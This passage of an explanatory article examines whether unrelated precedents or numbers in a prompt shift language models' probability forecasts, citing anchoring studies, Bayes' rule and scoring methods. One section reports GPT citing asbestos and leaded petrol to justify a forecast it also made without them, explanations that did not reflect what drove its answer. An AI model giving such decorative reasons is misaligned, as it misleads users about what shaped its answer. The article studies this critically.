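# Whether an unrelated historical precedent in the prompt changes a language model's forecast

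## When a past case should change a forecast

People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely something is, such as a ceasefire holding or a new technology ending in disaster. The model's answer is a forecast, meaning a stated probability or quantity for something the forecaster does not yet know. Users often add more than the question to the prompt, the written input the model responds to. They may paste in a news story, bring up a similar affair from ten years ago, or compare the situation with a famous catastrophe. A past case that appears in the prompt together with its outcome is a precedent. Some precedents are good evidence that a forecaster should use, but others resemble the question only on the surface.

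Suppose a payroll-software company called Apollo has filed to sell its shares on the stock market, and someone asks a model for the probability that Apollo will withdraw the filing before the end of March. The prompt might mention that another payroll-software company, of about the same size and advised by the same bank, withdrew its own filing last month. That withdrawal is relevant because the bank is probably calling the same reluctant investors for Apollo. The prompt might instead mention that the crew of Apollo 13 had to give up their Moon landing in April 1970 after an oxygen tank exploded. The landing was also called off, but the mission has only a name in common with the company, so it is an unrelated precedent, meaning one that gives no evidence about the question asked.

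### From prompt to probability

A language model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each draw depends on the prompt and on all the tokens generated so far, as *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) explains. The "15" in an answer of "15%" comes out of the same procedure as any other word. (Two kinds of probability are in play here, and it is easy to mix them up. The model might have a 40% chance of writing "15" and a 25% chance of writing "20". The forecast is the number it writes.)

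In practice, a model usually gives its forecast at the end of a longer text. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, has published the prompt its own bots used in early 2026. It contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for deciding the outcome, many paragraphs of news summary and the date. The model must then write how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, before giving its answer in the form "Probability: ZZ%".

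A precedent can affect the forecast in two ways, because it is part of the input both when the model generates the scenarios and when it generates the number. If Apollo 13 appears in the Yes scenario, the number depends on the model's own sentence about Apollo 13 as well as the user's. No step filters out irrelevant text. Training may teach a model to give such text almost no weight, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be tested.

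A prompt can reasonably influence a forecast without adding facts about the question. For example, the Metaculus prompt also reminds the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. That reminder is meant only to change the forecast, and it is probably good advice.

*BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether models revise their probabilities rationally, uses the word "beliefs" only for the probability estimates a model gives when asked, and does not assume that they match anything inside the model. Experiments on precedents need only these estimates. They compare the model's answer to the plain question (the baseline forecast) with its answer to the same question plus the added material, so they can measure a change in the forecast without assuming that the model has changed its mind.

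### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Suppose that over the past two years 20 software companies of Apollo's size filed to list their shares, and 3 of them withdrew. Those 20 companies are the reference class, the set of past cases the forecaster counts from. The share that withdrew, 3 in 20 or 15%, is the base rate. Without other information, 15% is a sensible forecast, though with so few cases, one more withdrawal among the 20 would have made it 20%.

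To combine a precedent with the base rate, the forecaster needs the precedent's likelihood ratio. This is the probability of finding such a precedent if the outcome is going to happen, divided by the probability of finding it if it isn't. Suppose that, across many past filings, 40% of the companies that withdrew had seen a close competitor withdraw shortly before, compared with 20% of the companies that went ahead. The likelihood ratio of a competitor's withdrawal is then 40 divided by 20, or 2.

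Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is at its simplest when one works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 3 to 17. Doubling them gives 6 to 17, which is a probability of 6 out of 23, or about 26%. Counting companies gives the same result. Out of 2,000 filings, 300 (15%) end in withdrawal, and 120 of those 300 companies had a competitor withdraw first. Of the 1,700 companies that go ahead, 340 had a competitor withdraw first. That makes 460 companies in Apollo's position, and 120 of them, or about 26%, withdrew. A precedent can also lower the forecast. If a competitor had just listed its shares with great success, and that event had a likelihood ratio of one half, the forecast would fall from 15% to about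 8%.

Now the Moon landing. The crew of Apollo 13 turned back in 1970 whether or not a payroll company withdraws its filing next March. The probability of that precedent is the same in both cases, so the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 3 to 17, and the forecast stays at 15%. This is what "unrelated" means, put exactly: a likelihood ratio of 1. How vivid or how gloomy the story is does not enter the calculation. (That somebody chose to mention it could be a faint hint in itself.)

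The correct shift for a related precedent is harder to determine, because the ratio depends on what the forecaster has already used. If the competitor is one of the 3 withdrawals among the 20 cases, the base rate already includes it, and raising the forecast again may count the same event twice. If it is a 21st case, no more like Apollo than the others, the base rate becomes 4 in 21, or 19%. If it resembles Apollo closely enough to justify the full ratio of 2, the forecast rises to 26%. A model may also know of the case from its training, so that the reminder adds nothing to the baseline forecast. This is a good reason to run experiments with unrelated precedents, because the correct shift is then zero and nobody has to estimate a ratio.

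Asking the model for the likelihood ratio does not solve the problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system with one version that applied Bayes' rule explicitly, using a language model to judge each new piece of evidence. When the researchers asked for the log-likelihood ratio in a single step, the model gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign, so evidence for an event counted against it. They got better results by asking separately how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not.

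People also disagree about which past cases are relevant. One forecaster takes the 20 software companies as the reference class. Another prefers the five companies that Apollo's bank advised last year, two of which withdrew, and starts from 40%. A third goes back to the crash of the early 2000s. The five companies resemble Apollo more closely, but there are very few of them, and there is no formula for how narrow the reference class should be. AI forecasters have the same problem. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten copies of a model research each question independently. The paper lists "over-anchoring to an incorrect base rate" among the reasons single runs are unstable, so a supervising model looks for disagreements between the copies, including disagreements about the base rate, and runs further searches to settle them.

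The claim that a precedent is unrelated can be wrong. If investors avoided companies with unlucky names, Apollo 13 would have a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. A clean test needs a precedent that no sensible person would put in the reference class. A bank failure from another country and another decade would be a poor choice, because a model might be right to change its forecast slightly in response.

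### Measuring a shift

Researchers mostly use one of two measures. The older one comes from psychology and deals with anchors, which are numbers that people see before making an estimate and that may pull the estimate towards them. In the 1990s, Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* set out a quantitative method for studying this pull. One group of people estimated a set of uncertain quantities without an anchor. Other people first judged whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number, then made their own estimate. The low and high anchors were the 15th and 85th percentiles of the first group's answers.

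The anchoring index is the gap between the typical estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the gap between the anchors. *What have I just done?* recounts a classic question that asks for the length of the Mississippi after an anchor of either 70 or 2,000 miles. If the median estimate is 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,300 after the high one, the index is 1,000 divided by 1,930, or about 0.52. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025), which applies the index to language models, gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people. The index also works for probabilities. If a model forecasts 14% after an anchor of 10% and 24% after an anchor of 60%, the index is 10 divided by 50, or 0.2.

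An important limit is that the index needs numbers to divide by. The story of Apollo 13 contains no rival estimate of the chance that a company withdraws its filing, so it has no anchoring index. What one can measure is the log-odds shift: the logarithm of the odds with the precedent in the prompt, minus the logarithm of the odds in the baseline forecast. Going from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the shift is 0.69. Going from 50% to 67% also roughly doubles the odds and gives about the same figure. This suits forecasts better than percentage points do. A rise from 1% to 2% is a large revision, with a shift of 0.70, while a rise from 50% to 51% is hardly a revision at all, with a shift of 0.04. (Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so an experimenter has to cap them somewhere.)

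The log-odds shift can be compared with the shift that Bayes' rule implies. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. An unrelated precedent has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the shift should be zero.

Models differ a lot in how much they respond even to real evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to sixteen pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses and added up the shifts in log-odds. After all sixteen, the total shift towards the truth differed about threefold between models in log-odds. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had raised the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 1.4, and Qwen3, without its step-by-step reasoning, by about 2.7. So a model that hardly reacts to an unrelated precedent may be recognising that the precedent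 is irrelevant, or it may hardly react to any evidence. To tell which, an experiment also needs to include informative evidence.

Added material can also distort a forecast by weakening the model's original leaning, whichever answer the material supports. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) splits a model's log-odds after it reads new material into two parts: the effect of the material, and the model's original log-odds multiplied by a weight. Under Bayes' rule the weight is 1, so the forecaster keeps all of the original leaning and adds the evidence to it. On a set of arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so they kept only part of their original leaning.

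The weights from arithmetic should not be applied directly to forecasting. But suppose a sentence about the Moon landing cut the weight to one half and added no push towards either outcome. The forecast would rise from 15% to about 30%. This could look like pessimism caused by a story of failure, even though the forecast had only drifted towards 50%. One way to check is to try a second unrelated precedent with a happy ending, such as Apollo 11. If both stories raise the forecast by the same amount, the rise was not caused by how the story ended.

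### Shifts and chance

A model draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt can give 12% on one run and 19% on the next. If one run without the precedent gives 12% and one run with it gives 19%, that is almost no evidence that the precedent changed the forecast.

The amount of variation between repeated runs depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make each of 6,075 forecasts three times from identical inputs. About 96% of the total variance was between cases and only about 4% between repeated runs. That is steady enough for comparing cases, but less reassuring for detecting small shifts. Because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 4% of the variance means a run-to-run standard deviation one fifth as large as the overall one. If forecasts across a set of questions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, repeated runs of a single question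 would typically vary by about 4 points, which is as large as many suspected effects.

The remedy is to repeat both prompts and compare averages. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and the precedent adds 3, then with one run of each prompt, chance alone produces differences of about 7 points, which hides the effect. With 20 runs of each, the chance difference between the two averages shrinks to about 1.6 points, and with 100 runs to about 0.7, at which point an effect of 3 is clear. Huang and colleagues put most of their questions to each model 100 times per condition. They counted a high-and-low-anchor question as showing an obvious effect only if the difference was statistically significant and the anchoring index was above 0.4. The index threshold is useful because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs.

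The timing of the runs also matters. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* warns that a model's distribution of answers may shift over time, even with the same model version, settings and prompt. A researcher who collects all the baseline forecasts on Monday and all the forecasts with precedents on Thursday could mistake a difference between days for an effect of the precedent. Running the two kinds of prompt in random order avoids this.

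### When a moved forecast is also a worse one

A forecast can change for no good reason and still end up closer to the truth, so accuracy must be measured separately from whether the change was justified. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

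The score on one question is not enough to show that an unrelated precedent harmed a forecast. If a model gives a 15% chance that Apollo will withdraw its listing, its squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, if Apollo goes ahead and 0.85², or 0.7225, if Apollo withdraws. If a mention of the Moon landing raises the forecast to 26% and Apollo then withdraws, the error falls to 0.5476, so the score improves even though the change was unjustified.

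An unrelated precedent that shifts a model's forecasts can noticeably worsen its Brier score over many questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) states that the expected score is lowest when the forecaster gives the true probability. If the true probability is 15%, a forecast of 15% scores 0.1275 on average and a forecast of 26% scores 0.1396. The difference, about 0.012, is the square of the 0.11 error. Alur and colleagues improved their score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 by averaging ten runs. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search improved the score from 0.152 to 0.142. An unrelated precedent that moved every forecast 11 points away from the true probability would cancel either gain.

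All this assumes that the baseline forecast was right, and it may not be. Alur and colleagues found that models tend to hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. An irrelevant success story that raised the answer from 60% to 70% would then improve the expected score. The model would still have responded to something that wasn't evidence, and a story of failure would have lowered the forecast just as easily. Because a precedent can shift a forecast without making it less accurate, an experiment has to measure the shift and the change in accuracy separately.

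A Brier score means little without a comparison, since some sets of questions are easier than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares models with a baseline that ignores the individual questions and always predicts the base rate of the whole set. On questions from the betting site Polymarket that were settled in mid-2025 or later, this baseline scored about 0.216. Four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6), given only the question and no search, did a little better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192.

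The best forecasting systems of late 2026 are far stronger than that, because they search the news and combine many runs. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in the newest comparison, from December 1, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable by July from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human results date from 2024, and Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they stay fixed while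 the machines improve. Dominus (2026) adds in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were shown. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which most people ask, were about six months behind the specialised systems in November.

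## Irrelevant reminders of the past, in people and in models

Psychologists studied whether superficial resemblances to the past sway people's judgement decades before anyone tested this on a language model. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) reports three small experiments. In the first two, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented college players. Players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position got higher ratings. Experience does not seem to have prevented this effect, since coaches assess players for a living.

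In the third experiment, which comes closer to forecasting, Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked them how to resolve it. Incidental details of the crisis resembled either the Second World War or Vietnam. These details should not have affected the decision, but the students' recommendations depended on which war they resembled.

Americans have long cited World War II and Vietnam to argue for opposite policies. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) describe the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when hawks presented Saddam Hussein as a new Hitler who had to be stopped early and doves warned of another Vietnam. They consider it hardly an exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy.

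A recommendation differs from a forecast, though, because it depends on what a student thinks is right as well as on what the student expects to happen. A reminder of Hitler could affect either. The crisis had no real outcome, so nobody can say whether the reminders made the advice worse. The experiment was also very small. Even if the 42 students formed only two groups of 21, the group averages would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The effects that small experiments find therefore tend to be large.

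### Calling a case to mind and handing it over

In Gilovich's experiment, the students had to think of the earlier war themselves, whereas a user who includes the story of Apollo 13 in a prompt about a share listing gives the model the precedent.

Spellman and Holyoak treat these as separate steps. To reason from a past case, people first retrieve one from memory. Then they match its parts with the parts of the present situation, draw conclusions from the match and check them against what they know. According to the experiments that the two psychologists review, surface resemblance matters most at the first step. Once people have a case in front of them, they pay more attention to causes and can mostly set aside resemblances that have no causal importance. (The separation is not complete, since surface features sometimes affect the matching too.)

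If models behaved like people, an unrelated precedent stated openly would distort a forecast less than a detail that subtly brings one to mind, because the mismatch would be easy to see. This is only a guess, since a model's text generation has no separate retrieval step of this kind. Experimenters should therefore test both a prompt that tells the whole story of Apollo 13 and one that only mentions, for example, that the company's lawyers are based in Houston.

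People who accept the same precedent can still interpret it differently. In the two days after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to say who everybody else was. Of the 42 students whose answers were complete enough to analyse, 21 matched President Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with itself in World War II, while 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. The other 8 mixed the two readings. Both readings are coherent, but they give the United States quite different roles.

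### A phone called P97

Gilovich returned to incidental details in a 2008 study with Critcher. They asked 207 people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States rather than Europe. The phone was called the P97 for some participants and the P17 for others. The P97 group predicted 58.1% on average and the P17 group 51.9%, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations.

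*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, ran the phone-name experiment with 6,826 people. The average estimates were 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. The anchoring index was about 0.01, down from about 0.08 in the original study. Both values are far below the 0.4 to 0.6 that is usual when people have to consider an anchor before they answer.

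Computer keyboards were one possible explanation for the failed replication, because the number keys might themselves act as anchors. Critcher and Gilovich had used pencil and paper to avoid this. Klein and colleagues also used pencil and paper at 11 sites, with 1,112 people, and found a slight difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed attempt, a 2020 study of price estimates by Shanks and colleagues.

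The replication doesn't refute the 1981 experiment, because "P97" is only a number, while the Second World War comes with a well-known lesson about how to treat aggressors. It does weaken the general idea that people are influenced by incidental details, and it shows how far off an estimate from a small sample can be. Another result from the same project suggests how much of such effects may remain in a large sample. In a story about a water shortage, people who read about "consumers" trusted the others less to save water than people who read about "individuals" did. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations in the original experiment, which had 77 participants. With 6,608 participants it was 0.12, about a seventh as large but still statistically clear.

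So it seems reasonable to take from Gilovich that reminders of the past can sway a judgement, and to leave open by how much.

### Lessons about real events

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) provides better evidence about people's actual forecasts. It reports four experiments, three of them preregistered, on predictions about real political events.

In the first two experiments, some participants read that the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, and others read that the appeasement of Germany at Munich in 1938 had. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they read a made-up newspaper article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Finally, they divided 100 percentage points among three things Iran might do within five years, such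 as using nuclear energy for civilian purposes or for weapons.

If the lesson carried over, readers of the Munich text should have expected worse results from a conciliatory America, and readers of the Versailles text worse results from an uncompromising one. Neither the 132 Belgian students in the first experiment nor the 392 British adults in the second showed this pattern overall. Signs of it appeared among people who followed the news less and knew less about Iran. In the second experiment, well-informed people tended, if anything, to go against the lesson.

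The third experiment had 361 participants and kept the precedent the same, changing only its lesson. Everyone read about the American strikes on Al-Qaeda targets in 1998. One group then read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the other that they had prevented something worse. Both groups forecast how an Italian operation against the Islamic State would turn out. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected less success, with an adjusted average of −9.59 against −5.30 on a scale from −100 to 100. The lesson had no detectable effect on the expected chance of a terrorist attack in Italy. (The paper's own table of unadjusted averages has the groups the other way round, at −4.89 and −13.07, although they started out almost level. Perhaps someone swapped two columns, but it makes the result harder to lean on.)

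Across all four experiments, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, rising to 0.24 for people whose knowledge of the present situation was one standard deviation below average. These precedents had some relevance to the present situation. Munich, for example, was at least a negotiation with a hostile government, and a reasonable person might learn something from it. If an explicit lesson from a roughly comparable case moves people's forecasts this little, an irrelevant reminder would probably move them less.

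The link between knowledge and the effect of an unrelated precedent is most worth testing on models. A model's training data contains a great deal about the Iranian nuclear programme and probably almost nothing about a mid-sized payroll company, so such a precedent might shift the model's forecast more for the company than for Iran.

### Six models and three histories

*The Next Big Thing is Me* (2026), a newsletter article, reports the closest test with language models. The author gave six models about thirty pages of true history to read and then asked them what humanity's next great leap would be. One version of the history covered progress, such as vaccines, the printing press and electrification. A second version, of the same length, covered disasters, such as Chernobyl, leaded petrol and the drying up of the Aral Sea. The third was an equal mix. According to the author, none of the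 versions mentioned AI.

OpenAI's GPT predicted the spread of AI whichever history was in the prompt, and rated the future as mixed every time. Google's Gemini made predictions closer to the history it was given. After the history of progress, which included the beginnings of farming, it predicted cereals engineered to take their own nitrogen from the air. After the disasters, it predicted a move from lasting plastics to materials designed to break down. Trinity, a small model from Arcee, predicted self-improving AI after the history of progress and dimming the sun with aerosols when the history included some disaster. When the history contained only disasters, it predicted a treaty on AI following a catastrophe.

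The models also differed in how the tone of the history affected their forecasts. Forecasts from Anthropic's Claude became gloomier and less confident as the history became darker, and Claude was the only model to give a plainly negative forecast, of a crisis of antibiotic resistance. Grok's forecasts instead presented the disasters as problems that people were about to solve, such as the overuse of antibiotics. An average over the six models could hide both shifts, because they would partly cancel out. An experiment on precedents should therefore report each model separately, and record the size of the shifts as well as their average direction.

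The article gives very few counts. The prediction that AI agents would become a general infrastructure for thinking made up nearly half of GPT's answers, and Gemini named AI in "barely a fifth" of its own, but the article does not say how many answers that was. It links to a public repository that is meant to hold the code and every forecast, but the text identifies the models only by family, not by version. Some of its claims are also less precise than its results. The author writes that the models brought the subject back to AI every time, which can't be right if Gemini named AI in only a fifth of its answers.

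On nearly identical inputs, Mistral's model predicted human-level AI in one run, food grown from cells in the next and a circular economy in another. A single answer after each historical precedent would therefore prove very little about the precedent's effect.

The article also describes no run without a history, so there is no baseline forecast, and it compares the three histories only with each other. The histories differed in subject as well as mood, so Gemini may have moved from crops to plastics because of the topics in the prompt rather than the gloom. A cleaner version would keep the subject the same and change only how the stories ended, for example by comparing vaccines that worked with vaccines that failed. The answers were also descriptions of the future without probabilities, dates or rules for deciding whether they came true, so they can't be scored or used to calculate a shift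 in log-odds.

Given these limits, the newsletter is best read as a set of examples. It shows that several kinds of reaction exist, but not how common each one is.

### The same forecast for different reasons

GPT made the same forecast after the history of progress and the history of disaster, but justified it differently. After the history of progress, its justification was that AI, like transistors, electrification and the internet, grows out of improvements that build on each other. After the history of disaster, it compared AI with CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), asbestos and leaded petrol, because people adopt useful things before they understand the harm. The author compares this to a psychic's cold reading, in which the psychic embellishes a safe guess with whatever the customer has let slip.

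Part of this criticism seems unfair, because the histories contained very little new evidence. The models almost certainly knew of Chernobyl and the printing press already. The article advises readers to try a history that "ought to change its mind", but it never explains why any of these histories should. By the standard of the likelihood ratio, GPT's steadiness was closer to correct than Trinity's swings.

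The explanations are harder to defend. GPT gave asbestos and leaded petrol as reasons for a forecast that it also made without them, so the forecast cannot have depended on those cases. On a charitable reading, the model used the disasters to illustrate a forecast it made on other grounds. The two explanations don't contradict each other, since a technology can grow through steady improvement and also spread before people understand its dangers. But a user who reads "like CFCs, asbestos, leaded gasoline" will naturally think that the document they supplied influenced the answer.

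An experimenter could separate these readings by deleting the cited cases from the history and asking again many times. The cases had some influence if the forecast changes, but were only decoration or illustration if it stays the same and the model just cites other cases.

GPT's answers suggest that a precedent can appear in a model's written reasoning without affecting its conclusion. Researchers therefore can't measure a precedent's influence by counting how often models mention it. Similarly, if someone uploads a company's strategy document and gets back a forecast that refers to it in every paragraph, those references don't show that the document changed the forecast. The user can check by asking the question again in a fresh conversation without the document, as the newsletter also recommends.

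### Twenty invented nations

Ljubisa Bojic's *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* comes nearer to the kind of number an experiment needs. Two language models made 600 forecasts of the chance that each of 20 invented nations would collapse, using four different theories of history. The summary on Bojic's website also shows forecasts from "plain reasoning", which would serve as a baseline. (The figures would fit a design with three runs for each model, nation and method: 2 × 20 × 5 × 3 is 600.)

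One of the theories shifted the forecasts towards collapse. There were seven flips in that direction and none in the other, where a flip presumably means that the verdict on a nation changed. If flips were independent and equally likely in either direction, all seven would go the same way about once in 64 tries. But the ranking of the nations hardly changed, with a correlation of .98.

These two results are consistent. Suppose that plain reasoning gives four nations a 10%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of collapse, and that a gloomy theory doubles the odds for each. The new forecasts are about 18%, 57%, 75% and 89%. The order is the same, and the correlation between the old and new forecasts is 0.99, but the second nation's forecast changes from probable survival to probable collapse. A shift that affects every case in the same way barely changes the correlation, so a study that reports only correlations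 could miss the effect of a precedent entirely.

How much such a shift matters depends on what the user wants to know. An aid agency deciding which of the 20 nations to worry about most would get nearly the same list under either method. Someone asking about a single nation, as most people do when they want a forecast from a chatbot, would get a noticeably higher number and have no list to compare it with. Bojic's headline figures leave out the average size of the shift, which would be the most useful figure to have.

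A theory of history serves as an instruction about how to reason, including which signs of decline to look for and how much weight to give them, so this is not a test of unrelated precedents. If someone asks a model to apply a theory in which every civilisation decays, and the model then forecasts more collapses, it has done what they asked. The reminder about the status quo in the Metaculus prompt is an instruction of the same kind. The story of Apollo 13 contains no instruction, so a shift in the forecast because of it could not be justified in this way. Bojic's result does show that added text can shift a whole set of forecasts and leave the comparisons between cases almost intact, but it doesn't show whether an irrelevant story would also do this.

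Using invented nations instead of real history lets the experimenter control all the evidence, because a model can't remember what happened to them and knows only what the prompt says. But invented nations never actually collapse or survive, so we can't tell whether the gloomy theory made the forecasts better or worse. They may also exaggerate how far a forecast would move on a real question if models resemble Ghilani and colleagues' participants, who relied on the past more when they knew little about the present.

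A small change to Bojic's set-up would test the effect of an unrelated precedent. The experimenter could keep the description of each nation, drop the theories, and add a paragraph about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in a strong wind in 1940. A second version could instead include a paragraph of the same length about the Golden Gate Bridge, which is still standing. Neither paragraph should change the forecast, since the first shares only the word "collapse" with the question and the second is also irrelevant. A third version would add a real clue, such as the fall of a neighbouring state with the same currency and creditors, to check that the model still responds to evidence.

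## Unrelated numbers placed before a question

Researchers have tested unrelated numbers on language models far more often than unrelated stories, because a number is easy to vary and its effect is easy to measure. In the classic 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped on 10 and 45% when it stopped on 65, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.36.

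The people in that experiment saw a random number and also had to compare it with the quantity they were estimating. Either step could have changed their answers, so later researchers tested the steps separately.

### A comparison, or only a number

Huang and colleagues test both on language models with SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions that a model drafted and people then selected and checked. Sixty of the questions use a comparison. For example, the model first judges whether the number of fjords in Norway is above or below 2,500, and may reply only "Higher" or "Lower". It then estimates the number in response to a question that doesn't mention 2,500. The anchors lie between half and twice the true value. The world's avocado growers, for instance, use about 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors for that question are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion.

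The other 40 questions follow an irrelevant statement. For example, the model reads "The slot machine stopped on 114" and then has to give the weight of a pelican in kilograms, with no request to compare the two. These questions are more similar to a forecast with an unrelated precedent, because the number gives the model no reason to move its answer towards it. By contrast, someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have picked 2,500 because it is plausible, so a small move towards it could be reasonable. A number from a supposed expert is a stronger hint still.

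Huang and colleagues calculate an anchoring index for the comparison questions because these have a high and a low anchor. Each irrelevant statement has only one number, so they use the relative error instead, which is the average difference between the answers with and without the statement, as a share of the answer without it. If a model estimates the pelican's weight at 8 kg without the slot machine statement and 10 kg with it, the relative error is 0.25. The threshold for an obvious effect is 0.4 for the anchoring index and 0.2 for the relative error.

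| Model | Index after a comparison | Questions with an obvious effect | Relative error after an irrelevant statement | Questions with an obvious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 0.54 | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 0.62 | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 59% | 0.30 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 0.23 | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 0.23 | 34% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 39% | 0.33 | 45% |
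| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 0.27 | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 0.16 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 0.11 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 0.08 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 0.11 | 15% |

After a comparison, six of the eleven models had average scores within or above the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6. These averages are probably a little too high, because Huang and colleagues drop the minus sign when a high anchor lowers the estimate, so a question on which the model moved the wrong way still counts as anchoring.

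In eight of the eleven models, irrelevant statements noticeably changed the answers to fewer questions than comparisons did. For GPT-4o, the share of questions affected was 37% with comparisons and 13% with irrelevant statements. In the two smallest models, irrelevant statements affected more questions than comparisons did, and a sentence about a slot machine or a sock drawer noticeably changed the answers to more than 60% of the questions.

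These two sets of percentages are only roughly comparable, because their thresholds and anchors differ. Some of the irrelevant numbers are also implausible as answers. One question asks by how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (about 15), after a statement that puts the number of notifications on your phone at 514. The relative error doesn't show the direction of a change, and it isn't zero when the statement has no effect. If a model's answers vary by 10% from run to run, two answers to the same prompt differ by about 11% on average, which equals GPT-4o's relative error. Huang and colleagues discard the most extreme answers, which lowers this difference somewhat, and their significance test should keep most of the noise out of the counts. But the small relative errors at the bottom of the table may reflect very little anchoring.

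### Whether reasoning helps

The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest anchoring index, and Qwen3 showed an obvious effect on only 2 of the 40 questions with irrelevant statements. But DeepSeek-R1 did no better than GPT-4o on those 40 questions, and both reasoning models also differ from the others in size and training, so the table can't show that the reasoning itself reduced the anchoring.

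A better test is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and compared DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with non-reasoning models from the same families. The models chose from numbered options in short stories about managers' decisions. An irrelevant number shifted all seven models' answers towards it, by 11% to 20% of the scale's length on average. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift.

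Kraishan tested only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, though. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning whatever the limit, and Claude averaged 620 at most. Only five of the 30 stories dealt with anchoring. Results from other studies also conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reuses SynAnchors questions to compare random with reliable sources. It cites one study in which reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations and another in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when they reasoned step by step. Reasoning may well help with some questions, but it can't be relied on to remove the effect of an unrelated number.

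### The slot machine and Gandhi's age

A model's average index is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether the answer to one particular question is likely to move. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, looked for a way to predict this, using the slot-machine sentence and 50 factual questions from a collection of anchoring experiments on people.

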